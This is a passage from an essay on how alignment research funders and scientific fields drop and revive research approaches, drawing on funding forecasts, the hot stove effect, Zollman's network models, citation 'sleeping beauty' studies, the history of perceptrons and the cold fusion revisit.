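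Funding may be becoming less concentrated. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, and $100 million from Macroscopic. Coefficient Giving's share of the total from these four would drop from about 82% to 59%. These shares are rough because some money appears in more than one row, and Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks generally. The bulletin's compiler also notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have all been in the field for a long time, so their memories of it may overlap a good deal.

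A funder's memory of past failures matters more when applicants have few other sources of money. Suppose a half-remembered failure gives each funder a 60% chance of dismissing a workable approach. With only one funder, the approach has a 60% chance of getting no money. With five, each able to pay for the work and judging independently, the chance that all of them dismiss it is about 8%. But if the five rely on the same experts and have heard the same story, the chance rises back towards 60%. More funders also make bad approaches harder to stop. If each funder turns down an unworkable approach 90% of the time, a single funder will support it 10% of the time, while at least one of five independent funders will do so about 41% of the time.

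In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, make up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and wrote that other donors could correct its blind spots. However, it also advises other donors, so their judgements may not be fully independent of its own. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Conversely, a grantee that keeps to such a limit and loses an outside donor might have to accept less from its main funder as well.

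A large funder can more easily find out why an earlier attempt failed than a donor with two or three employees can. Coefficient Giving, for example, has about 70 staff working on AI safety, according to the bulletin. A large funder can also support many speculative projects at once. One funder that understands past failures well might make better choices than several poorly informed ones.

How well a funder understands a past failure depends on how it learns about the field. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who would work with the funder's technical team, says that sections of the funder's calls for proposals usually require a long literature review and "takes from lots of external people". Both could pass on a field's verdict on an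 old approach. The literature may report that the approach failed without explaining why, and the outside experts may have picked up their opinions from one another, as the evaluators in the medical school experiments did.

Teams that Coefficient Giving turns down can apply elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, offered grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The UK government's AI Security Institute also makes grants through its Alignment Project. For comparison, the grant-listing site Granted AI reports that Coefficient Giving expected to spend roughly $40 million on its own call for technical safety research, and possibly much more if it received enough good applications.

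Funders' public reasons for ending a programme are harder to find than their reasons for starting one. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which is not an alignment programme. In the notice, posted on the fund's *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, Coefficient Giving said it would fund fewer projects than planned but did not explain the decision. Outsiders could not tell from the notice whether the funder had lost confidence in the work or had found a better use for the money. If alignment funders announce their exits the same way, other funders will have to guess at the reasons, and some may take the exit itself as evidence that the approach failed.

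### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

Krieger could measure responses to failure because drug companies must register their trials and generally announce when they stop a project, so each failure has a date and competitors hear of it. An alignment project may end without an announcement, as its members publish fewer papers and move to other work. Many people will never react to such a failure because they don't know it happened, while others may react to a rumour that an agenda has failed when it is still active.

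It is also fairly clear when two drugs use the same technology, since each acts on a particular molecule in a particular way. Alignment agendas have no such classification. When a method for reading a model's internal activity disappoints, people can reasonably disagree about whether this counts against that method, similar methods, or interpretability as a whole. Krieger's 109% and 17% figures depend on a classification that alignment researchers would first have to agree on.

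A phase II trial tests a drug in patients who have the disease it is meant to treat. Alignment researchers mostly test their methods on today's models, although many of the methods are meant for more capable ones. A poor result is therefore weaker evidence against a method's eventual usefulness than a failed trial is against a drug's. A funder who reacted to it as strongly as the drug companies did would probably be overreacting, even if the companies were right.

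Failures in alignment research should also go out of date faster than failures in drug trials. The human body works much as it did ten years ago, so a drug's failure then is probably still a good guide. AI models, computing power and research tools change a great deal in a year or two, and any of them may have been what the failed alignment work lacked.

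## Why an early bad result can end a good approach

A company that abandons its own drug after a rival's failure never finds out whether the drug would have worked. People who drop a research approach early usually don't find out either, because only further trials could show whether their first results were unlucky.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people who return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they ate badly. Someone who happens to get an excellent meal at a mediocre restaurant goes back and soon learns that it is mediocre, but if he happens to get a bad meal at a good restaurant, he stays away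 and never learns that it is good. He therefore corrects most of his overestimates and few of his underestimates, even if he draws sensible conclusions from every meal.

Denrell and March showed that this kind of learning works against risky and new alternatives in particular. Many alignment agendas are both. Results from a risky approach vary widely, so the first few can easily be misleadingly bad, and a new approach has no earlier successes to offset them.

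*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the effect arises even when a poor start leads people to collect less evidence rather than give up completely. In the paper's example, an option has a true average payoff of zero. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two samples average 1, ten more bring the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and falls below zero about 59% of the time. A funder who responds to disappointing early results by making one further grant instead of ten would be in much the same position.

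A learner can do better by using Bayes' rule, which gives less weight to small samples. Denrell showed that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average, but that most of them still end up too pessimistic, while a minority with high estimates bring the average up. A research field goes through its history only once, so a correct average across many learners doesn't protect it from ending up too pessimistic.

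### A worked example

Suppose researchers know that their standard approach succeeds half the time. A new approach succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. A group starts to try it with no opinion about how good it is, so that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely (a *uniform prior*). By Bayes' rule, after *s* successes and *f* failures the group's estimate of the success rate is

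(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

This falls below one half as soon as failures outnumber successes. The group then returns to the standard approach for good.

Call the chance that this ever happens *r*. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and then the group stops at once. If the first trial succeeds, failures must first draw level and then go one ahead. Each of these steps has probability *r*, so

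*r* = 0.4 + 0.6*r*².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one applies because an approach that succeeds more often than it fails has a real chance of never falling behind. The group therefore drops the better approach with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

Three fifths of these losses happen on the first trial. The group's estimate then stays at one in three because no new evidence comes in. The group still gives the new approach a one in four chance of being better than the standard one.

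If the new approach succeeds only 40% of the time, the group is certain to drop it eventually, after five trials on average. Groups that drop the 60% approach also do so after five trials on average, and their records show the same sequences of successes and failures with the same frequencies, so someone who reads the records years later can't tell the two approaches apart. If half of all new approaches succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 40% of the time, then 40% of the dropped ones were better than the standard approach.

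The group can lower its risk of dropping the better approach by waiting until failures outnumber successes by three. Failures then have to gain a lead of one three times over, so the risk falls to (2/3)³, or about 30%. But the group now takes 15 trials on average to drop a 40% approach, ten more than before, and those ten trials yield about one fewer success than the standard approach would. If good and bad approaches are equally common, waiting gains more successes than it loses once the group would go on to use a good approach for more than about 27 trials. If bad approaches are nine times as common, the threshold rises to about 240 trials.

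Denrell and March observed that people also try more risky and new things when they remember their experience less reliably. In the example, a group that twice dropped the new approach, forgot why, and started again from nothing before settling the matter would also run a 30% risk and spend 15 trials on a 40% approach. Forgetting is a crude form of patience, and Denrell and March warned that it has the same drawback, since people also persist longer with poor approaches.

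### Ten groups, one record

Suppose ten groups try the 60% approach, each keeping its own record and ignoring the others. The probability that all ten drop it is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Typically, about three keep going and find out how good it is.

If the ten groups instead pool their results in one record, check it after every trial and follow the same rule, they act as a single group. The risk of losing the better approach is again two thirds, even though ten times as many people are working on it.

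| How the groups decide to stop | Chance that all of them drop a 60% approach | Average total trials before all of them drop a 40% approach |
|---|---|---|
| One group, when failures lead by one | 67% | 5 |
| One group, when failures lead by three | 30% | 15 |
| Ten groups with separate records, when failures lead by one | 1.7% | 50 |
| Ten groups with a pooled record, when failures lead by one | 67% | 5 |
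| Ten groups with a pooled record, when failures lead by ten | 1.7% | 50 |

Ten groups that pool their results but give up only when failures outnumber successes by ten run exactly the same risk of abandoning a good approach as ten separate groups, for the same effort. In this example, keeping separate records helps only because the groups together tolerate more failures before all of them give up.

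Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in online ratings, which are pooled records of this kind. Low ratings put off customers who might have corrected them, so a shared rating that is too low lasts longer than one that is too high. They tested their model of this effect in an online experiment and on more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp.

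The figures in the example depend on several assumptions, including how much the approaches differ. If the new approach succeeds 51% of the time, a group that stops when failures lead by one will drop it in 96% of cases, but if it succeeds 90% of the time, the risk is only 11%. The example also assumes that the groups react to every result. If they looked at the pooled record only after every ten trials, the risk would fall from 67% to about 27%.

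The example also assumes that the groups never think beyond the next trial. A group that expected to use the new approach for years would accept some early failures for the sake of what it might learn. The example further assumes that trials are independent and that the success rate never changes. Researchers usually get better at a method as they use it, so its first trials are likely to be its worst, and dropping it early is then a bigger mistake than the example suggests. Separate records will also help much less than the 1.7% figure implies if all ten groups lack the same tool.

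### Zollman's networks

Researchers usually see some of their colleagues' results and miss others. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this situation in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), using a model he took from two economists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using imaginary doctors who have an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that could work either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The true figure is 50.1%, but the doctors don't know this. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug she favours. After each round she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

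A doctor who prescribes the old drug produces no evidence about the new one. If every doctor comes to favour the old drug, the evidence stops and the group can never correct its mistake. This can easily happen when the drugs are so similar. Even though each doctor treats 1,000 patients per round, the new drug, which is better, will look worse than the old one in about 46% of the rounds in which a doctor uses it.

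Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all the results with groups arranged in a circle, where each member sees only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but more often on the worse option. When everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all give up on the better option at once. In a circle, only a few people see those results, and others keep using the better option long enough to persuade their neighbours to return to it.

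In later simulations, Zollman found that stubbornness could have the same effect. Researchers who began with very strong opinions didn't abandon an approach after a few bad results, and groups of them did best when everyone saw all the results. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly informed, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient diversity*, meaning that its members should pursue different approaches for long enough to find out which is best, and then settle on it.

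*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) provides some experimental support for this. In the study, 180 data scientists worked on difficult statistical modelling problems. In each of eight paired trials, members of one group could see the best solutions from the whole group, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups than in the sparser ones. By the end, the sparser group had found the better solution in all eight trials. In four of them it found the best possible solution, which no fully connected group did. Both kinds of group tried new solutions equally often, but members of the sparser groups explored a wider range of them.

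Brackbill and Centola designed the task to match the conditions under which theory predicts this result. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the system undid any change that made their solution worse. A field that let people persist with a method while it was worse than the alternatives might not need the sparse network. Brackbill and Centola note that earlier experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

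### How narrow the conditions are

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with groups of four to 100 researchers and success rates for the better option of 50.1% to 70%, running each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage was already below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5%.

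Larger groups also had little to gain from communicating less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of simulations and the circle in all of them. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Less communication made a clear difference only when a few researchers, getting little data each round, had to choose between almost equally good options.

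This seriously limits Zollman's result but doesn't refute it, since Rosenstock and colleagues never found the circle doing worse in this model. They doubt that anyone knows which real communities meet the conditions, and they argue that there are better remedies even for those that do. Researchers can keep investigating an approach that looks less promising, or a field can agree on how much evidence to require before accepting or rejecting a theory. In both cases everybody can still see all the data. The comparison between pooled and separate records in the worked example leads to the same conclusion. In a preprint of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) had gone further and called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the abstract of the published version.

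Zollman now largely accepts the limit. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that diversity has little benefit when a problem is easy, and that many ways of preserving it have serious drawbacks, such as slower agreement and sometimes polarisation. He also explains that researchers left to themselves may explore too little, because whoever tries the less promising option bears any loss, while everyone else can learn from the result.

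Larger groups may not always be safer. In the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, every extra researcher runs trials, so a larger group has more evidence. But Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) expect larger groups to run a higher risk of getting stuck with a poor choice when individual experience is unreliable and people rely more on what others do. Presumably, extra people make a field safer only if they test an approach themselves instead of repeating the verdict of others.

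### The ulcer case again

Zollman's main historical example was Palmer's 1954 study of stomach ulcers, which he argued had been too influential. If fewer doctors had read it, or if more had been stubborn enough to doubt it, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria and the field might not have lost thirty years.

Radomski and colleagues report that doctors had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer. Their evidence is a search of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. "Acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145.

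The count is incomplete because it covers only papers in English that one medical database had indexed under the right headings. Software had assigned those headings without human supervision for 80 of the 186 search results. But the difference between four and 145 is so large that missing papers probably would not change the result much. People who think Palmer's study caused the abandonment have not produced comparable evidence.

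Radomski and colleagues also find the usual story implausible in itself, because a misleading result that spreads widely reaches more people who might see what is wrong with it, as well as more who might accept it. They think a field normally splits when this happens, and the controversy keeps both theories alive. This may be too optimistic, since the critical letters that Chen and colleagues studied reached few of the people who went on citing the criticised papers.

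Without Palmer, they add, it is hard to find any historical case in which good communication led a field to drop a good theory. Mendelian genetics and continental drift were also neglected for long periods, but for other reasons. This is a fair criticism of a model meant to describe real science, but the shortage of known cases is weak evidence, because most premature abandonment would go unnoticed.

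The corrected history may fit the hot stove effect better than it fits Zollman's networks, since most researchers stopped looking for bacteria after a run of poor early results. The success of acid control had also raised the standard a bacterial theory had to meet.

Events after 1954 also count against reducing communication as a remedy. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, by all reports very successfully. In Zollman's simulations, this kind of isolated dissenter rescues the group, and his neighbours always see his results and take them at face value. But Lykoudis could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities eventually fined him.

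### A small field that reads the same forums

Alignment research as a whole may be too large for Zollman's result to matter much, but a single agenda may not be. Even a thousand people, spread evenly over the 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review, would leave only about 14 on each, in a handful of teams. Each team produces a few results a year, and it is often hard to tell whether one method is doing better than another. These are roughly the conditions under which Rosenstock and colleagues found that Zollman's result matters. If the people working on an agenda also read the same forums, they all see nearly the same results soon after they are posted.

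The worked example suggests that researchers should react more slowly rather than read less. For instance, they could judge an agenda once a year on all its results instead of after each disappointing post. A team can also decide before it starts how many attempts it will make, so that it doesn't abandon the approach after an early failure.

It also matters whether people post their results or only their conclusions. Zollman describes a standard puzzle in which a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. If the first person announces red, he must have drawn at least two red marbles. If the second person then draws two blue and one red, she should also announce red, because their combined draws are evenly split at worst and mostly red otherwise. Nobody after her learns that she drew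 mostly blue. The whole group can therefore settle on the wrong colour even when all their marbles together pointed to the right one, and groups in laboratory experiments largely do behave like this. Similarly, a forum comment that only declares an agenda dead gives readers a conclusion without the experimental results behind it.

Verdicts can be useful too. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists choosing between the older theory that a burning substance loses a component called phlogiston and the newer theory that it takes up oxygen. One group saw changes in weight, which favoured oxygen, while the other saw only how much gas the burning substance absorbed. When the groups exchanged only what each theory predicted, the second group went on favouring phlogiston. When the groups also shared how strongly they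 favoured each theory, both came to favour oxygen.

The verdict helped in this case because it summed up what people with better evidence had seen. On a forum, ten people who say an agenda failed may all be repeating the same post. Readers could tell firsthand evidence from repeated claims if each person said whether they had tried the approach, how many times, and what happened.

Somebody also has to keep running trials, but individual researchers have little reason to work on an approach that most of their colleagues have given up on. A funder can pay one team to continue for a fixed number of attempts. It should probably choose a team whose results other researchers will take seriously, since Lykoudis's successes did not help the field.

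## How dropped ideas return, from citation studies to neural networks

Most dropped ideas have no team paid to keep trying them, so they return only if somebody goes back to them, sometimes decades later. Returns are easiest to count for single papers, because citations are dated. People who study citations call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if other researchers hardly cite it for years and then cite it heavily.

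### Measuring a late awakening

Early studies had to decide how long a paper must sleep and how many citations count as waking up, and their results depended on those choices. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure without such thresholds, the *beauty coefficient*. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year in which the paper received the most citations. For each year up to that peak, take the gap between the line and the actual citations, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of the results:

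*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ),

where *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations in its first five years. The line from the first year to the peak rises by 2.5 citations a year, so the gaps between the line and the actual counts are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0, and *B* is 15. If the paper had received five citations in the fourth year, that year's gap would be 2.5, which divided by the five citations adds only 0.5, and *B* would be 8. A paper whose citations grow steadily, such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, scores zero. A paper that receives no citations for eight years and then peaks at ten in the ninth scores 35.

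Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for more than 22 million papers published since 1900. The scores tailed off gradually, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and the team concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional. That holds for mild cases, but only about one paper in a hundred scored above 33, so the paper with eight empty years would be in the top 1%. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which was rarely cited until 2002.

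The readers who rediscover a neglected paper often come from another field. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977, for example, Wayne Zachary published an anthropological study of how a small group split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the data became a standard test case in the new field of network science.

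In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) restated his earlier finding that a paper's chance of waking after a deep sleep declines as a power law with the length of the sleep, so each doubling of the sleep cuts the chance by the same proportion. For physics papers published from 1980 onwards, he counted a paper as awake if it averaged at least five citations a year over the decade after its sleep.

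| Citations during the sleep | Woke after five years | Woke after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 of 653,483 (1 in 9,200) | 3 of 330,189 (1 in 110,000) |
| At most one a year on average | 1,801 of 1,522,091 (1 in 850) | 389 of 1,035,533 (1 in 2,700) |

Doubling the length of the sleep cut the chance of awakening to about a third for papers with a few citations and to about a twelfth for papers with none, although the last figure is based on only three papers. A few citations seem to help keep a paper findable.

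The papers that do wake are often useful. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), van Raan reported that patents cited 16% of the 389 physics papers that woke after ten years, compared with about 4% of papers in general. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because he selected papers that were eventually well cited, while the general figure includes many papers that nobody ever used. He also found that the depth of a paper's sleep did not predict its later scientific or technological influence.

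### An unread paper and a rejected programme

Most sleeping papers were never rejected, so these figures don't give the odds that an abandoned research programme will return. Nobody argued against the 1927 paper that introduced a better way to calculate the margin of error on a proportion. It had few citations until the late 1990s, and it needed only readers with a use for it. A rejected programme has already had plenty of readers, many of whom remember reasons for not trying it again. Researchers may even keep citing its papers as examples of what went wrong, in which case the beauty coefficient would miss them.

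An idea can also be in wide use while the paper that introduced it is rarely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis is one of the top fifteen sleeping beauties, with an awakening date of 2002. Statisticians had used the method for decades by then, usually without citing Pearson.

But one finding from the citation studies may also apply to programmes. Ke and colleagues noticed that the top sleeping beauties in physics fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic were largely ignored and then rediscovered together. Some of these papers had eminent authors, including Albert Einstein, so the researchers suggest that a topic can be premature however well known the people who introduce it.

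### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks are the best-known example of a rejected programme that came back. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US Office of Naval Research, built a machine called the perceptron that learned to classify simple images. It had a "retina" of 400 sensors connected to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight output units. Each output unit added up its incoming signals, each multiplied by the strength, or weight, of its connection, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. The machine learned by adjusting only these weights, so researchers now call it a single-layer network. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights would sort the images correctly, his procedure would find one in a finite number of corrections.

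In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked which tasks no set of weights could perform. They connected each intermediate unit to only part of the retina, since a unit connected to all of it could do the whole task itself. They proved that telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even (*parity*) requires at least one unit connected to every point. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece (*connectedness*) requires units connected to more and more points as the retina grows, without limit.

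One version of the connectedness proof is short. Take a long figure in which each end can be drawn in two ways. The original figure is in pieces. Changing either end joins it up, but changing both leaves it in pieces again. Suppose that each unit sees only a small patch, so that none sees both ends. Let *s* be the amount by which the output unit's total exceeds its threshold for the original figure, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts that changing the left and right ends add to it. To classify the first three figures correctly, the machine needs

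*s* ≤ 0, *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0.

Both *a* and *b* must therefore be positive, so *s* + *a* + *b* is positive too. Whatever the weights, the machine then wrongly classifies the figure with both ends changed as being in one piece. The same argument, with two inputs in place of the two ends, shows why a single output unit cannot compute exclusive or.

The people who built perceptrons already knew that single-layer networks were limited, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which drew on interviews with many of them and on their publications. In 1962, Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems and called one of them, connectedness, among the most baffling. A year earlier, another researcher had used exclusive or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and had pointed out that more layers would remove them. But nobody in the field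 knew how to train those layers. When a single-layer network gives a wrong answer, it is clear which weights to change, but with several adjustable layers, someone has to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert said little about multilayer networks. They judged that extending their study to these networks would be sterile, but called it important to confirm or reject that judgement and added that "perhaps some powerful convergence theorem will be discovered". Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had nevertheless treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it described what perceptrons could do. Minsky had sounded less troubled in 1981, when he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop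 to those".

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block reviewed the book in 1970 and wrote that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary handhold for the final structure, since perceptron researchers were mainly interested in networks with more layers and feedback. He also pointed out that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover showed one connected pattern and one disconnected pattern, and it was almost impossible to tell by eye which was which. This was a fair defence of perceptrons as models of human vision, but it didn't help researchers train networks with a second layer.

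### Why researchers had already left

By the time the book came out, two of the three main American groups had moved on. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had worked on multilayer networks and, as he told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he turned to antennas, where his method for training a single layer was proving very useful. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. Its members hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began to build a robot. Rosenblatt continued with a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but he had little money, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

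So the book came after most of the decline, much as Palmer's ulcer study came after doctors had largely given up on bacteria. But Minsky's arguments had circulated at conferences since the late 1950s, so he may have influenced the decline well before 1969.

Olazaran argues that technical merit did not settle the controversy. He says Minsky and Papert benefited from the rise of symbolic AI, the digital computer and the support of the military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), while their opponents were too few and isolated to reply. But he follows a school of sociology in assuming from the start that evidence alone never closes a scientific dispute, so his research could hardly have found that it did. His own interviews also suggest a good technical reason for leaving neural networks, since capable people had spent years on the training problem without solving it. Widrow's decision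 to work on something else looks sensible even in hindsight, but it was a mistake to remember the unsolved problem as impossible.

The people involved also disagree about why the money ran out:

- Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because of his links to the peace movement. But Yovits's office funded him anyway, so this can't be the whole explanation.
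- Marvin Denicoff, who worked there later, said that the office could offer only $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. ARPA could give millions, but Rosenblatt promised no large practical pay-off and never attracted that kind of money. Denicoff was certain that this was so well before the book appeared.
- A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research money to serve a military need. It applied to the 1970 budget, which is too late to explain the troubles of the mid-1960s, although the growth of American science funding had already slowed by then.
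- Papert acknowledged that he and Minsky were driven partly by the belief that neural networks were wasting research money. In his essay *One AI or Many?* he mocks the usual version of events as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, in which the artificial sister has the natural one killed for her funding.

Denicoff's account fits the dates best, but he was defending his own office's decisions about twenty years later. A funder who had heard only that "the money stopped after Minsky and Papert" would be wrong about the order of events and probably about the cause.

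### What arrived later

Some work on neural networks continued in the 1970s in neuroscience and psychology, especially in Europe and Japan, and Widrow's training rule spread through telephone equipment and modems. A group with roots in psychology was largely responsible for bringing neural networks back into AI in the 1980s, which fits the finding that long-neglected papers tend to be picked up by other disciplines.

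By then researchers had a way to train several layers. *Back-propagation* starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This works badly with units like Rosenblatt's, which switch abruptly at a threshold, because a small change in an early weight usually has no effect on the output. Units that respond smoothly avoid this problem. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces the method back to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s. If that is right, a form of the method already existed while Widrow was looking for it, but the perceptron researchers did not know about it.

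Even with back-propagation, it took until about 2012 for most AI researchers to accept deep networks, which have many layers. Hooker mainly blames the hardware. She uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Training a deep network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, work that can be done in parallel. But the standard processors of the time handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Researchers built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but several suited symbolic AI better, and others cost too much to improve without a consumer market.

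The solution was the graphics processor (GPU), which manufacturers had developed to draw video game images quickly. Drawing images also requires many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

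Software had also favoured symbolic AI. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn until the 1990s, handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. Convenient tools for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

The third condition was data. A deep network has many weights and needs many examples to set them well. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs released in 2009, provided those examples for image recognition, and the results that won over the sceptics were obtained on it. Because better chips, larger datasets and improved training techniques arrived within a few years of each other, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Hooker concedes that, in general, nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. The word "lottery" may also exaggerate the role of luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points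 out that researchers can influence which hardware gets built, and advises them to develop algorithms for new chips before these are widely available.

An idea can also look like a failure today because the conditions it needs are missing. Hooker reports that capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips that most researchers now use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word, because chip designers now optimise for the dominant kind of language model. Likewise, an alignment method might perform badly because it is a poor idea or because it doesn't suit current tools. A new tool can also remove an old obstacle, as AI-written proofs may be doing for formal verification.

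### Do old ideas return when their opponents die?

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. If so, a dropped idea might return only after the people who remember rejecting it have left the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They grouped papers by topic, much as in Azoulay's study of retractions, and identified about 3,000 small subfields where these scientists had worked. They then compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

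After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their contributions were also disproportionately influential. The number of papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of rarely cited papers did not increase.

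Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars had not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a federal funding panel and another three had edited a journal. The increase was larger where the star had been especially prominent. It seemed smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or formed a close-knit group, although several of these differences were statistically weak.

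The study supports the idea that a leading scientist's presence can discourage newcomers, but it gives little support to the idea that dropped ideas return after that scientist dies. Papers that drew on recent work increased after a death, while papers that drew on older work did not. The newcomers did not generally overturn what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results outside the life sciences. The return of neural networks did not depend on the death of Minsky, who had been on the winning side of the dispute over them, since they returned twice before he died in 2016.

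### A revisit that confirmed the verdict

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce this "cold fusion" failed, and within about a year most physicists had dismissed it. Working on the subject became bad for a scientist's reputation.

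In 2015 Google began funding about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion, on the view that the field might have given up on it too soon. The project cost about $10 million. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, published in *Nature* in 2019, that they had found no sign of the effect. In 420 tests, metal powders heated in hydrogen produced no unexplained heat. When the researchers fired pulses of deuterium ions at palladium, they found none of the tritium, a product of fusion, that an earlier team had reported. They also tried to pack palladium with as much deuterium as supporters of cold fusion consider necessary, but could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations, so that part of the claim remains incompletely tested.

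The project did produce better instruments for measuring heat, along with new knowledge about metals that absorb a lot of hydrogen. Building on some of this work, Berlinguette's group reported in 2025, again in *Nature*, that they had bombarded a palladium target with deuterium ions and used an electric current to load it with more deuterium, which raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. Physicists already knew that such bombardment causes fusion, and the device used vastly more energy than it released, so this was not the effect that Fleischmann and Pons had claimed. The original verdict has held up well, but the stigma around the subject had probably also kept people away from some respectable research in related areas.

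### Why revival stories give no success rate

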